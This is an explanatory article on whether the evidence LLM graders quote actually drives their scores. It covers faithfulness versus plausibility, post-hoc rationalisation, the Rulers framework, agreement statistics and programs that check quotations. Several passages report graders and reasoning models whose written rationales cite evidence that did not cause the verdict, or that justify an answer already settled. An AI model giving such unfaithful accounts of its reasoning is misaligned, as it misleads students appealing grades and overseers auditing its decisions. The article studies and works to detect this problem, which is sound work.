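# Whether cited evidence drives the scores that language models assign

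## What it means for a score to rest on its cited evidence

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now mark essays, exam answers and the output of other language models. A model used this way is called a grader or, in much of the research literature, an LLM judge. It receives a text and a rubric, which sets out the criteria and describes each score level, and it returns a score or a verdict. Most graders can also return a rationale, which gives written reasons for the score and often quotes or points to passages of the graded text. Those passages are the cited evidence. They may have produced the score, as a reader would naturally assume, but nothing in the grader's output guarantees it.

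Automated scoring is older than LLMs. In the 1960s, Project Essay Grade scored essays from hand-picked features such as word counts and syntax patterns, and e-rater and the Intelligent Essay Assessor followed in the 1990s and 2000s. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025), which recounts this history, lists the ability to give reasons as an advantage of LLMs over those systems. But LLMs are harder to inspect than a formula over word counts, which at least shows what went into the score. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) quotes a report on the Duolingo English Test, an online language exam, as saying that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability".

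Graders also differ in how they read a rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares a grader that sees one criterion at a time and returns a verdict with an explanation to one that reads the whole rubric at once and returns a verdict for each criterion. The study favours the first arrangement because of the halo effect, in which a general impression of a piece of work influences the marks for its separate qualities. Through this effect, a score can depend on something other than the evidence cited for it.

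Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, note that students use grading explanations to understand their results, instructors to calibrate their marking, and institutions to validate their assessments. A student who appeals against a grade has little else to argue from. If the rationale faults a particular sentence but the score came from something else, the student will contest the wrong point. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models, raise a similar problem. When a task has no single correct answer, a grader's scores can determine the ranking, and a researcher who doubts the ranking will read the rationales.

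Developers also use graders in training, where the grader's score serves as a reward and the model shifts towards outputs that score higher. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, describe LLM judging as central to both evaluating and aligning language models. If a grader quotes evidence but actually rewards length, the model in training will drift towards long answers, and developers won't be able to tell from the grader's rationales.

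### Four questions about one grade

In an invented example, a student writes a 20-sentence essay arguing that the town should close its centre to cars. One criterion of the rubric, "supports claims with evidence", is scored from 1 to 4. A 3 means that most of the main claims have specific support, and a 4 means that all of them do. The grader gives a 3 and quotes two sentences. Sentence 7 reads, "When the next town closed its high street to cars, shop takings rose by 8 per cent in a year." Sentence 12 reads, "In a council survey, six in ten residents said they would come more often if the streets were quieter." The grader adds in the rationale that the essay offers nothing to support its claim about cleaner air.

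We can ask four questions about this grade. Do the quoted words appear in the essay? Are they a good reason for the judgement? Did they affect the score? Is the score right?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Suppose the grader had instead quoted sentence 3 of the invented essay, "A town centre belongs to people, not to machines." A program could instantly confirm that the essay contains this sentence, but the sentence is a slogan and does not justify crediting the essay with evidence.

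Sentences 7 and 12, by contrast, are genuine quotations and decent reasons for a 3, but they may not have influenced the score. If the grader tends to give a 3 to any fluent essay of about this length, it will also give a 3 to a copy with both sentences removed.

Suppose the two sentences did affect the score, and the grader gives the copy without them a 2. The original 3 can still be wrong. Experienced raters might decide that most of the argument depends on the claim about cleaner air, that the student hasn't supported it, and that the full essay deserves a 2.

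A correct score also does not show that the grader relied on the evidence in its rationale. The raters might agree on a 3, and the grader might give a 3 because the prose is smooth, while its rationale cites sentences 7 and 12. A teacher who looks up the quotations, weighs them and compares the score with her own would find nothing wrong. The problem would show only when the grader scored another essay that was just as smooth but contained no evidence.

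The closest formal treatment of these distinctions comes from research on systems that retrieve documents and cite them when answering questions. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the cited document was among those the system retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. For example, a model asked for Germany's capital may read "Berlin" in a retrieved document and cite that document, or it may know the answer from training and then look for a document that agrees. The printed answer is the same either way. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were of the second kind, which they call post-rationalised. This figure is from 2024 and concerns question answering, so it doesn't estimate how often graders do the same, but it shows that the problem can be common even when every citation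 looks fine. Their definition doesn't require the answer to be true, and they point out that a wrong answer can have correct citations.

It is harder to judge whether a grade is right, because that requires a standard, and the standard may be unstable. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam answer to which three human examiners gave 1, 7 and 8, while three LLMs gave between 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave 1 objected that the candidate had left out Section 1023/1, the decisive provision. The examiner who gave 7 also saw that the candidate had not named the section, but took it as implicit. GPT-5.4 Pro recorded the same omission and gave 5.5. These two examiners and the model all noticed the omission but gave very different scores, so graders can evidently agree about the evidence and still disagree about the score.

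An LLM judge made a plainer error in *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). A system correctly answered a question about a fictional species of dragon and quoted the sentence it had relied on. The human reviewer gave the answer a 4, but the judge gave it a 1, the minimum. The paper's suspected explanation is that an extra framing sentence triggered the judge's check for contradictions.

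Researchers sometimes evaluate a judge's reason separately from its verdict. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) takes only cases in which a judge picked the better of two answers and checks whether the rationale names a specific strength or defect. A rationale such as "Answer A is more accurate" gets no credit. This test detects correct verdicts with empty reasons, but it misses those with a specific, true reason that played no part in the verdict, because a reader cannot tell from the rationale what led the judge to its verdict.

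### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. A rationale for a score is therefore faithful when it names what actually determined the score. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation, and wrongly believes that it describes the model's reasoning.

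They conclude from this that human opinion of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. People would not need the explanation if they could see how the model worked, so their approval can only measure plausibility. A panel of teachers can therefore judge whether sentence 7 is a good reason for a 3, but not whether the grader gave the 3 because of it.

An explanation can also be useful while misrepresenting what the system did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in its input as an "explanation". It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights would not show how the system reached those answers. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful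 or Fabricated?*, use "rationalization bias" for the corresponding fault in LLM graders, where a grader systematically produces rationales that persuade people but cite features that did not cause its verdict.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it doesn't match the model's behavior. They suggest asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task, and over which range of inputs. For example, a grader's quotations might track its scores well on "supports claims with evidence" but badly on "style", or track them well only for weak essays.

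People can also cite evidence that had little effect on their ratings. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had 152 psychology students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the full scene, and others read it without a description of the baby's messy crib, without a description of the baby, or without both. All then rated its emotional impact on a seven-point scale. Cutting either passage changed the average rating by less than 0.10, yet 86% of those who had read the crib passage said that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read that passage were shown it afterwards and predicted much the same effect.

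Because people who never had the experience gave the same account of it as people who did, the account probably does not come from observing the experience. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked for their reasons often rely on a general theory of what would be a likely cause. Their reports are right when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, and wrong when it is neither.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to marking, students watched an interview with a college teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. They then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. Most students who saw the warm version found these features attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for him had influenced the ratings. Those who saw the cold version said instead that his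 accent and manner had made them dislike him.

These findings have limits. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence the students were no better than the students' reports. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the article's legacy mixed because it is among the most cited in consciousness studies but no experimental programme had continued its work. Still, the novel experiment is the kind of test the essay case needs, in which someone cites a passage as influential, an experimenter removes it, and the judgement does not change. The evidence human markers cite may not drive their scores either, since according to Talsania and colleagues, tutors who mark holistically typically form an overall judgement first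 and justify it afterwards.

### Two routes from the text to the score

A causal diagram helps define "affected the score." It has three points: the graded text, the evidence the grader writes down, and the score. One arrow runs from the text to the written evidence, because the grader quotes what it has read. Another runs from the written evidence to the score, because writing out sentence 7, for example, may change the score the grader gives. A third runs directly from the text to the score.

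Any of these arrows may be missing in a given grader. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, studied the same diagram for reasoning problems, with the instruction in place of the text, the model's written steps in place of the evidence, and the answer in place of the score. They corrupted the steps while holding the instruction fixed, and altered the instruction while holding the steps fixed. With GPT-3.5 on school word problems, corrupting numbers in the steps cut accuracy from 74% to 2%, and altering the instruction made no significant difference, so the answer depended on the steps. When the same model added long numbers, corrupted steps left accuracy almost unchanged, at 76% against 78%, but a hint at a wrong answer in the instruction lowered it to 23%. Bao and colleagues describe the model in this case as explaining an answer when it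 appears to be reasoning toward one. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the finding that the diagram can differ from task to task within one model carries over to grading. A test on one criterion or one kind of text therefore does not show whether the evidence drives the score on others.

The diagram suggests two counterfactuals that are easy to confuse. The first asks what the score would be if the passage were not in the text. Removing sentence 7 from the essay removes its influence along both routes, since the grader can neither react to it nor quote it. The second asks what the score would be if the grader had not cited the passage. The essay keeps sentence 7 and the grader still reads it, so only the written evidence changes. This isolates the arrow from the written evidence to the score.

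Removing a cited sentence from the essay can affect the score differently from removing it from the rationale. Suppose that removing sentence 7 from the essay lowers the score from 3 to 2, but removing it only from the rationale leaves the score at 3. Then the sentence affected the score directly, and repeating it in the rationale had no effect. The rationale is still faithful, because the sentence it cites did determine the score.

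The opposite result is also possible. If sentence 7 is removed from the essay, the grader may quote a substitute, such as a figure in sentence 15, and still give a 3. Deleting the quotation from the grader's notes without replacing it may lower the score. A fabricated quotation is a clearer example. It can't be removed from the essay because it was never there, but a grader that has written down an impressive statistic may raise the score because of it.

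What it means for a score to rest on its cited evidence depends on who is asking. A student who appeals her score wants to know whether the cited sentence in her essay affected it. Finding out requires running the grader again on an altered essay. A testing body that hopes to control scores by controlling what the grader writes down needs the written evidence itself to affect the score, and checking this requires running the grader again with altered notes.

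### Which comes first, the score or the reasons

When a grader writes its score before citing evidence, the counterfactual about citing can be answered without an experiment. A language model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend only on the input and the tokens before it. If the grader writes "score: 3" and then quotes sentences 7 and 12, the quotations cannot have affected the score.

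This format is common. Marioriyad and colleagues had their judges return the number of the preferred response followed by a short reason. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) deliberately asks its judge for the score before the explanation, having found that this order agreed more closely with human annotators. Needing only the score also cut each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10. But in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges that gave a verdict with no explanation were generally less consistent than judges that explained themselves first.

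A rationale written after the score can still be true. The quotation cannot have influenced a score that was already written, but sentence 7 may have influenced the score directly while the grader read the essay, and the quotation may report this correctly.

An early experiment shows that the order in which a model writes its reasons and its score can change the score. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, asked several GPT models to rate the problems in 25 sets of dialogues from 1 (none) to 10 (severe), and varied only the output format. One version of GPT-4 averaged 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, although the reasons were similar. They conjecture that a later score can draw on reasons already written. A newer version of GPT-4 scored about the same either way, averaging 7.54 with the reasons first and 7.69 with the score first.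 They did not compare the scores with human ones, so the experiment does not show which order is better.

A model that writes its reasons first can base its score on them, but the score may already be settled when the first reason appears. Huang and colleagues looked for information about quality inside 25 small models as they processed 75 responses to a Taiwanese test of academic English. They trained a probe, a simple statistical predictor, on the models' activations (the internal numbers a network computes as it reads) at the point where the score would come next. At the best layer, the probe predicted human scores with an average R² of 0.77 for full essays and 0.43 for short answers (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the mean). So a good deal of information about quality is present before the model writes any justification. Huang and colleagues stress that this does not show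 whether the models use that information, and these models had not been trained to follow instructions.

Many current models generate a stretch of reasoning before the visible answer, and the user may see little or none of it. The amount of reasoning is often left to the vendor. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* ran its main comparison on default settings, which were medium reasoning effort for two of its judges and, for a third, a default that the intermediary serving the model did not document. With such a grader, the order of the score and quotations in the visible answer is weaker evidence than it seems. A score at the top of the answer still cannot depend on the quotations printed below it, but the grader may have copied out and weighed sentence 7 in the hidden reasoning. Similarly, when the quotations come first, the grader may already have settled on a 3 in the hidden reasoning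 before printing them.

A model may make its decision before its hidden reasoning begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a test for this on yes-or-no questions. The test averages a model's activations just before it starts to reason, separately for questions it goes on to answer "yes" and "no", and checks whether the difference between the averages predicts its answers to new questions. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), Cox and colleagues used activations from that point to predict final answers very accurately on most of their tasks, and flipped the answer in over half of cases by altering the activations. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did something similar with a model's decision to call an external tool. When their intervention reversed the decision, the reasoning that followed often justified the new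 choice. In other cases the model decides partway through its reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models typically settle on an answer fairly abruptly, often in a single step, and then write further steps that don't change the answer's probability.

Models do not always settle on an answer before working through the steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) interrupted two small Qwen models after each step of their work on school maths problems and asked for the answer at once. The models could not give the answer early on and only reached it by working through the steps. Grading an essay may resemble either case. A model probably needs the steps to work out an arithmetic answer, but it can form a general impression of an essay as soon as it has read it. A grader might therefore settle on a score early, though none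 of these experiments on reasoning tested a grader with a rubric.

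## What the grader should record

A second run on an altered essay can be compared with the first only if nothing else has changed, and checking that requires a record of the first run.

A usable grading record needs the graded text exactly as the grader received it, with its sentences numbered so that a program can find a cited sentence and an experimenter can specify which one to remove. It also needs the rubric, with a version number and a hash, which is a short string computed from the rubric file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so two grades with the same hash came from the same wording, regardless of version number.

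The record should give the full prompt, the settings and the exact model version, because vendors sometimes update the model behind a name. Settings include temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and the amount of hidden reasoning. For each criterion, the grader then gives a decision, a quotation with its sentence number, and a reason that connects the two, followed by the score. The raw output is also worth keeping in the order the model wrote it.

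The school has split "supports claims with evidence" into three checklist items, and the grader marks each 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (clear). The record for the invented essay begins with the essay's number (114) and length (20 sentences), the rubric version (2) and hash (7c1e), the logged model version, prompt and settings, and the score (3).

| Checklist item | Decision | Evidence | Reason |
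|---|---|---|---|
| At least one main claim has specific support | 2 | Sentence 7: "shop takings rose by 8 per cent in a year" | A measured result from the next town supports the claim about trade |
| Most main claims have specific support | 2 | Sentence 12: "six in ten residents said they would come more often" | A survey figure supports the claim about visitors, so two claims out of three have support |
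| Every main claim has specific support | 0 | Sentence 17: "Everyone would breathe cleaner air." | No sentence supports this claim |

A fixed rule turns the decisions into a score from 1 to 4. It divides the sum of the decisions by the highest possible sum, multiplies the result by 3 and adds 1. Here that gives 1 + 3 × 4/6 = 3. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and a student who appeals can see which decision lowered her score from 4 to 3.

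### A locked rubric and four kinds of evidence

LabRAI's *Rulers*, a scoring framework released in January 2026, produces records of this kind. It works with a frozen model, one the user does not retrain, and has three phases.

In the first phase, a language model converts an ordinary rubric into a "locked rubric bundle". The bundle contains a few traits (broad qualities such as organisation), descriptions of the score levels, a checklist, and rules for the evidence each checklist item needs. A program hashes the bundle, and the grader uses it unchanged for every text. One test set, ASAP 2.0, consists of student essays that human raters scored from 1 to 6 with a rubric for the essay as a whole. The model converted that rubric into four traits (position, evidence, organisation and language) and 20 checklist items.

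Locking addresses a known weakness. When the developers reversed the score levels to run from lowest to highest, some graders that worked from the raw rubric agreed much less with human raters, especially on ASAP 2.0. Rulers performed about as well in either order.

A person or model has to write the checklist, and the result varies between attempts. When the developers had GPT-4o convert each rubric three times, the traits stayed the same, but the evidence requirements were less stable. For ASAP 2.0, only one of the 60 items had no basis in the official rubric. For SummHF, a set of summaries with human ratings, an average of 11.7 out of 20 items required a quoted sentence, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Two bundles made from the same rubric can therefore require very different evidence, so an auditor needs the bundle as well as the rubric.

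The hash identifies only the checklist. If the vendor updates the model that applies the checklist, the scores may change while the hash stays the same, so LabRAI's claim that the hash "guarantees reproducibility" is too strong.

In the second phase, the grader receives the numbered sentences and paragraphs with the locked checklist, and marks every item 0, 1 or 2. A 2 requires clear positive evidence in the text. For each trait, the grader also briefly explains why the score is not one level higher or lower. To limit the halo effect, the prompt forbids identical scores across all traits unless these explanations justify them.

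A revised version of Rulers assigns each checklist item one of four evidence types when the model writes the bundle. The developers illustrate the types with an ASAP 2.0 essay in which a student urges readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a volunteer programme.

- A *local quote* is a passage from a single sentence. For the item on controlling grammar and spelling, the grader gave a 1 and quoted "oppurtunity of a lifetime".
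- A *span* is a passage from a paragraph, for qualities that a single sentence can't show, such as whether the student explains how the evidence supports the position.
- A *global diagnostic* is a short statement about the whole text with a few supporting quotations. The grader called the essay's progression "formulaic" and cited its stock phrases for introducing reasons and concluding.
- A *weakly groundable* item is one that no short quotation can fully justify, such as overall readability. The grader still makes a decision, but it lowers its confidence or flags the essay for a person to review.

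A program then looks for each quotation in the sentence or paragraph that the grader named. The types stop the program from treating a remark about the whole essay as a failed quotation, but they don't ensure that the evidence is good. For the item "Orders reasons in a coherent progression", the grader cited a sentence in which the student says there are "a few different reasons" to join. That sentence is in the essay, but it only introduces the reasons and doesn't show how they are ordered.

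In the third phase, called calibration, a statistical formula converts the trait scores to the human scale. The developers fit the formula to 200 texts that people have already scored, then apply it to new texts. This corrects a grader that is too harsh or too generous, or that bunches its scores in the middle.

### Whether a failed quotation changes the score

The published formula for Rulers calculates the trait scores from the checklist decisions, much as in the invented record. The formula does not include the quotations, so they can affect the score only by affecting a decision, or through some separate penalty when the program cannot find them.

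Quotations are less likely to affect the grader's decisions when they come after them in the output. The prompt tells the grader to rate all the checklist items and then supply quotations for each trait, and the printed example also puts each item's decision before its evidence. A quotation written after a decision cannot have influenced that decision, although it might influence the next one. With an evidence lock, the grader would supply the evidence before making the decision.

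There are also fewer quotations than decisions. LabRAI describes the default as two quotations for each high checklist decision on an essay, but the prompt specifies two per trait. The example essay has 20 decisions, and its verification summary lists eight pieces of evidence, which matches two quotations for each of four traits. An auditor testing a particular decision may therefore find no quotation attached to it. The invented record avoids this by giving every decision its own evidence.

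In the first version of Rulers, a quotation that failed the check could cap the score. The developers list this among the system's limitations, because a small formatting difference could make the program reject a genuine quotation and lower a deserved score. The cap can lower the grade when a quotation is fabricated, but an irrelevant quotation still passes if it appears in the essay.

The revised version is harder to assess. In its worked example, calibration uses eight numbers: four trait scores (4, 4, 3 and 3), the logarithm of the essay's length (7.74), the grader's confidence (0.85), its uncertainty (0.15), and an indicator for ties (0). The developers say that calibration can also use the number of invalid quotations, but the eight do not include it. All the quotations in the example passed, so it does not show how a failure would affect the score. A failed quotation might lower the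 confidence figure, and the final score with it, but the example gives no rule for this. In its description of the code, LabRAI promises "deterministic verification" of the quotations but does not say what happens to the score when one fails. An organisation that uses such a grader can find out by replacing one quotation in a stored record with a false one and rerunning the remaining steps.

In the worked example, the formula also takes the essay's length as an input, so two essays with identical decisions and quotations could in principle receive different scores because one is longer. The size of this effect depends on the fitted weights, which the example leaves out. For the Seagoing Cowboys essay, the trait scores averaged 3.5 and calibration produced a 4, which was also the human score. A student could not work out from the recorded quotations alone why she had received a 4 and not a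 3.

For an audit, the grader should record the uncalibrated score, the calibrated score and all the inputs to the calibration formula. If the two scores differ, the quotations can at most explain the uncalibrated score.

### Agreement with human scores

The developers judge Rulers by its agreement with human raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic compares the disagreement between two sets of scores with the disagreement that chance would produce:

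κ = 1 − (Σ w × O) / (Σ w × E)

The sums run over every possible pair of a human score and a grader score. O is the share of texts that received that pair, and E is the share that would receive it if the grader's scores were randomly shuffled among the texts. The weight w is the square of the difference between the two scores, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

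Suppose a teacher gives ten essays the scores 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. A grader agrees on seven of them but gives a 2 to the weakest essay and a 3 to the two best. The average squared difference is 3/10, or 0.30. Randomly pairing the same scores would give 1.06 on average, so kappa is 1 − 0.30/1.06, or 0.72. A grader that gives every essay a 3 matches the teacher on four of the ten, but its kappa is 0 because shuffling its scores would change nothing.

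Kappa also falls when a grader uses the scale differently from the teacher. If a grader ranked the essays as the teacher did but scored each one a full point too low (on a scale with room at the bottom), its kappa would be only 0.62. Calibration can raise kappa by correcting this difference, even if the grader reads essays no better than before.

The table gives kappa for the revised version of Rulers, using GPT-4o-mini, and for two simpler methods. The single-score method asks for one overall score. CheckEval turns the criteria into checklist questions but does not verify quotations. All three methods received the same calibration on 200 human-scored texts.

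| Test set | Rulers | Single score | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (student essays) | 0.708 | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| SummHF (summaries) | 0.398 | 0.366 | 0.389 |
| DREsS (essays by learners of English) | 0.529 | 0.345 | 0.328 |
| WebNLG (text written from data) | 0.614 | 0.561 | 0.582 |

Rulers is clearly ahead on the two sets of essays. On the summaries, it leads CheckEval by 0.009, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.03, so the two are indistinguishable. Its lead on WebNLG is also small relative to the standard errors. With 50 calibration texts instead of 200, Rulers fell behind both simpler methods on the summaries, with a kappa of 0.281 against 0.362 for the single score.

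These comparisons test the whole system. Rulers also reports an ablation, which removes one part at a time to measure what each contributes. In the first version, removing the quotation check and its caps lowered kappa from 0.728 to 0.690 on ASAP 2.0, from 0.337 to 0.328 on SummHF, and from 0.521 to 0.470 on DREsS. Removing calibration lowered kappa much further on ASAP 2.0, to 0.264.

In the revised version, kappa on ASAP 2.0 is 0.708 with the evidence step and 0.683 without it. The gap is smaller than the second figure's standard error of 0.041, so the evidence step may add nothing to agreement on these essays. The fall on DREsS in the first version is the largest of the three. The developers attribute it to the fact that scores for language-learner essays depend on errors and content that a grader can point to.

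Even a large fall would not show that any particular score depended on the passages quoted for it, because the instruction to find quotations might make the grader read more carefully.

### Other ways to lay out a record

Rulers ties a quotation to a decision but keeps little of the reasoning between them. Educational measurement has a fuller scheme. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats a test score as the conclusion of an argument, which designers should write down before they collect any answers. The parts of the argument come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The *claim* is what we infer about the learner, the *data* are the observations, and the *warrant* is the rule that makes those observations evidence for the claim. *Backing* supports the warrant, and a *rebuttal* is another explanation that would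 weaken the inference.

Xiong and colleagues apply the scheme to the design of scoring prompts. In that case, the claim is that the scores reflect what the rubric defines, the backing might be agreement with expert raters, and a rebuttal might be that the scores change when someone rephrases the prompt. The scheme also fits a single decision. For the invented essay, the data are sentence 7, the claim is that the point about trade has specific support, and the warrant is that a measured change in a comparable town counts as specific support. A rebuttal might be that takings rose everywhere that year.

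Most rationales combine the quoted evidence and the warrant, the rule linking that evidence to the score, in a sentence such as "the essay uses good evidence, citing an 8 per cent rise in takings". If the grader records the warrant in a separate field, a teacher can accept the quotation but reject the rule. She might think, for instance, that a figure without a source is not specific support. An experimenter can also use the warrant to decide what to change. If the figure is supposed to matter because it is a measurement, replacing "rose by 8 per cent" with "rose a little" should lower the score.

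Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)*, trained three models to give a rating, an explanation and supporting citations together. A program discarded training examples whose citations did not appear word for word in the source. The trained models can place a citation after each claim in the explanation or collect the citations at the end. Placing them after each claim is better for an audit because it shows which claim each passage is meant to support, but it is slower because the model has to write more.

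Hsu and colleagues tested citations by having models evaluate 50 summaries of customer-support conversations. Twelve machine-learning experts judged whether each rating and explanation was correct, and listed the passages they would have cited for each claim in the explanation. Most models did well on ratings and explanations, which the researchers call relatively easy tasks, but the models other than the researchers' own often struggled to cite accurately. An expert can therefore accept an explanation whose citation is wrong. Comparing a model's citations with the experts' tests only whether the cited passages support the claims.

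A grader that calls a summary incomplete will often quote the conversation, because the missing material appears only there. The grader therefore needs to record which document each quotation comes from, so that the quotation check searches the right one.

Some organisations may need only a spreadsheet. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that sends each row of a Google Sheet to a model separately and writes the answer in the same row. It also logs the model, the prompt, the rows and the time of each run. In one case study, GPT 5.2 scored persuasive essays by 13- and 14-year-olds twice with the same prompt, and each time it gave a score and a justification with quoted evidence. Both outputs stayed next to the essay and the human scores, and the scores from the two runs were highly consistent.

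In their other case study, GPT 5.2 read 23 interview transcripts and counted the mentions of certain topics. It found 43 or 44 mentions of institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people, while the published human count was 33. Lu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they kept the passage behind every count. A researcher can therefore read the extra passages and decide whether the model overcounted or the people missed some, which would be impossible with only the totals.

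### Criteria that no quotation can show

An essay can fail many criteria by leaving something out. For example, a rubric may give credit for answering a counterargument, and the essay may not answer one. No sentence in the essay is evidence of the omission, so a grader that must quote something will quote an irrelevant passage.

The last row of the invented record has the same problem. Sentence 17 shows that the student makes the claim about cleaner air, but not that the other 19 sentences offer no support for it. When a score depends on something missing, the grader can record what it looked for, which sentences it searched, and the nearest thing it found. For example, it might write, "Counterargument: none in sentences 1–20; nearest is sentence 9, which mentions drivers but does not give their objection." A student can refute this by pointing to a sentence that contains a counterargument,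 although a program cannot confirm that there is none.

Hsu and colleagues left coherence out of their citation test because they could not define what a grader should cite to show that a text is coherent. A reader learns very little from a citation of a whole paragraph. They add that citations make more sense when the text is incoherent, because the grader can point to where it breaks down. A sensible rule for criteria like coherence is to require quotations for faults and to accept a short statement about the whole text when the grader finds none.

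Sometimes the grader lacks the information it needs to decide. If the rubric requires students to use figures from the class reading, and the grader has not received the reading, giving a 0 would penalize the student for an omission that nobody has confirmed. Autorubric, a framework for grading with rubrics, includes a "cannot assess" verdict for such cases.

The scoring rule then has to cover "cannot assess" verdicts. Suppose the grader had given that verdict on the third item in the invented record. The score is still 3 if the rule counts the item as 0, but becomes 1 + 3 × 4/4 = 4 if the rule leaves the item out. This choice changes the score by a full point and has nothing to do with the essay, so it belongs in the locked rubric.

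### Whether splitting the rubric costs accuracy

All these records require the grader to divide a judgement into parts, which may make the judgement worse. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, a paper on a tool from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) cite recent studies in which a simple rubric-based grader matched or outperformed more complex methods across several domains. If splitting the criteria lowers accuracy, a testing body gets an orderly record but worse grades.

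The comparisons with Rulers give this objection some support. One method in them scores each trait separately and combines the results. Even after calibration, it agreed with human raters less well than a single overall score did on three of the four test sets. Its kappa was 0.496 on ASAP 2.0, against 0.541 for the single score, and 0.090 on the summaries, against 0.366. Splitting a rubric is clearly not an improvement in itself. Rulers splits it further, into 20 items, and does better than the single score, but it also differs in several other ways. It uses more tokens too, about 4,800 for an ASAP 2.0 essay compared with 1,400 for the single score.

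The halo effect is still a reason to judge one criterion at a time, though whether it outweighs the drawbacks of splitting up a judgment may depend on the rubric. "Supports claims with evidence" divides fairly naturally into claims and their support, but dividing "writes persuasively" into 20 items may miss what an experienced reader responds to.

A school can find out which method works better for its own rubric by having the grader score a few hundred essays twice, once with a single score and once with a score calculated from its decisions, and comparing each set with teachers' marks. If the single score agrees better, the school can use it and still require numbered quotations and reasons, losing only the arithmetic that links decisions to the score.

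## Checking that quotations are real and relevant

If a grading record has numbered sentences, a program can check whether the quoted words appear in the essay without using a language model. The program needs the quotation, the sentence number the grader gave, and the exact text the grader received.

1. Normalise the quotation and the text. Convert curly quotation marks to straight ones and every kind of dash to a hyphen, reduce each run of spaces and line breaks to one space, and rejoin words that a line break has split. Keep every word and digit.
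2. Look for the quotation in the named sentence, as an exact substring that starts and ends at a word boundary. If it is there, it passes.
3. If not, look for it in the rest of the text. A quotation found there is genuine but in the *wrong place*.
4. If it appears nowhere, look for long pieces of it. When pieces from different places make up the whole quotation, the grader has *stitched it together*.
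5. If that fails too, find the most similar passage in the text. If one is close, the quotation is *altered*, and the program prints the differences. If nothing is close, the quotation is *invented*.

When evidence runs over several sentences, step 2 can search the named paragraph. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a framework, Rulers, that does this.

The word boundaries in step 2 matter because "takings rose by 8" is an exact substring of "takings rose by 80 per cent". Normalisation could also make a wrong figure match, because one standard Unicode routine turns 10² into 102. The check also needs a minimum length, since "the town" would match many sentences in the essay. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions with a quotation after each claim, and required each quotation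 to be between 20 and 512 characters long.

The table shows how each failure might look in the invented essay on closing a town centre to cars.

| Quotation the grader returns | Sentence named | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "six in ten residents said they would come more often" | 7 | Wrong place: the words are in sentence 12 |
| "shop takings rose by 18 per cent in a year" | 7 | Altered: the essay has 8, not 18 |
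| "When the next town closed its high street to cars, six in ten residents said they would come more often" | 7 | Stitched together from sentences 7 and 12 |
| "Hospitals nearby treated 40 per cent fewer asthma attacks" | 14 | Invented: no sentence is close |

A wrong sentence number is usually a slip, which the program can correct and log. An altered quotation needs closer checking, because a changed character may correct a spelling or change a figure. The stitched quotation uses only the student's words, but it makes a survey about quieter streets read as a result from the next town. If a quotation is invented, there is no evidence for the decision.

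### Ellipses, repeats, scans and translations

A grader may shorten a long sentence with an ellipsis. The program can split the quotation at the ellipsis and check that the parts appear in the named sentence in the same order. But "The closure did … reduce trade" passes this test when the source reads "The closure did not reduce trade". A person reviewing the record therefore needs to see the omitted words next to the quotation.

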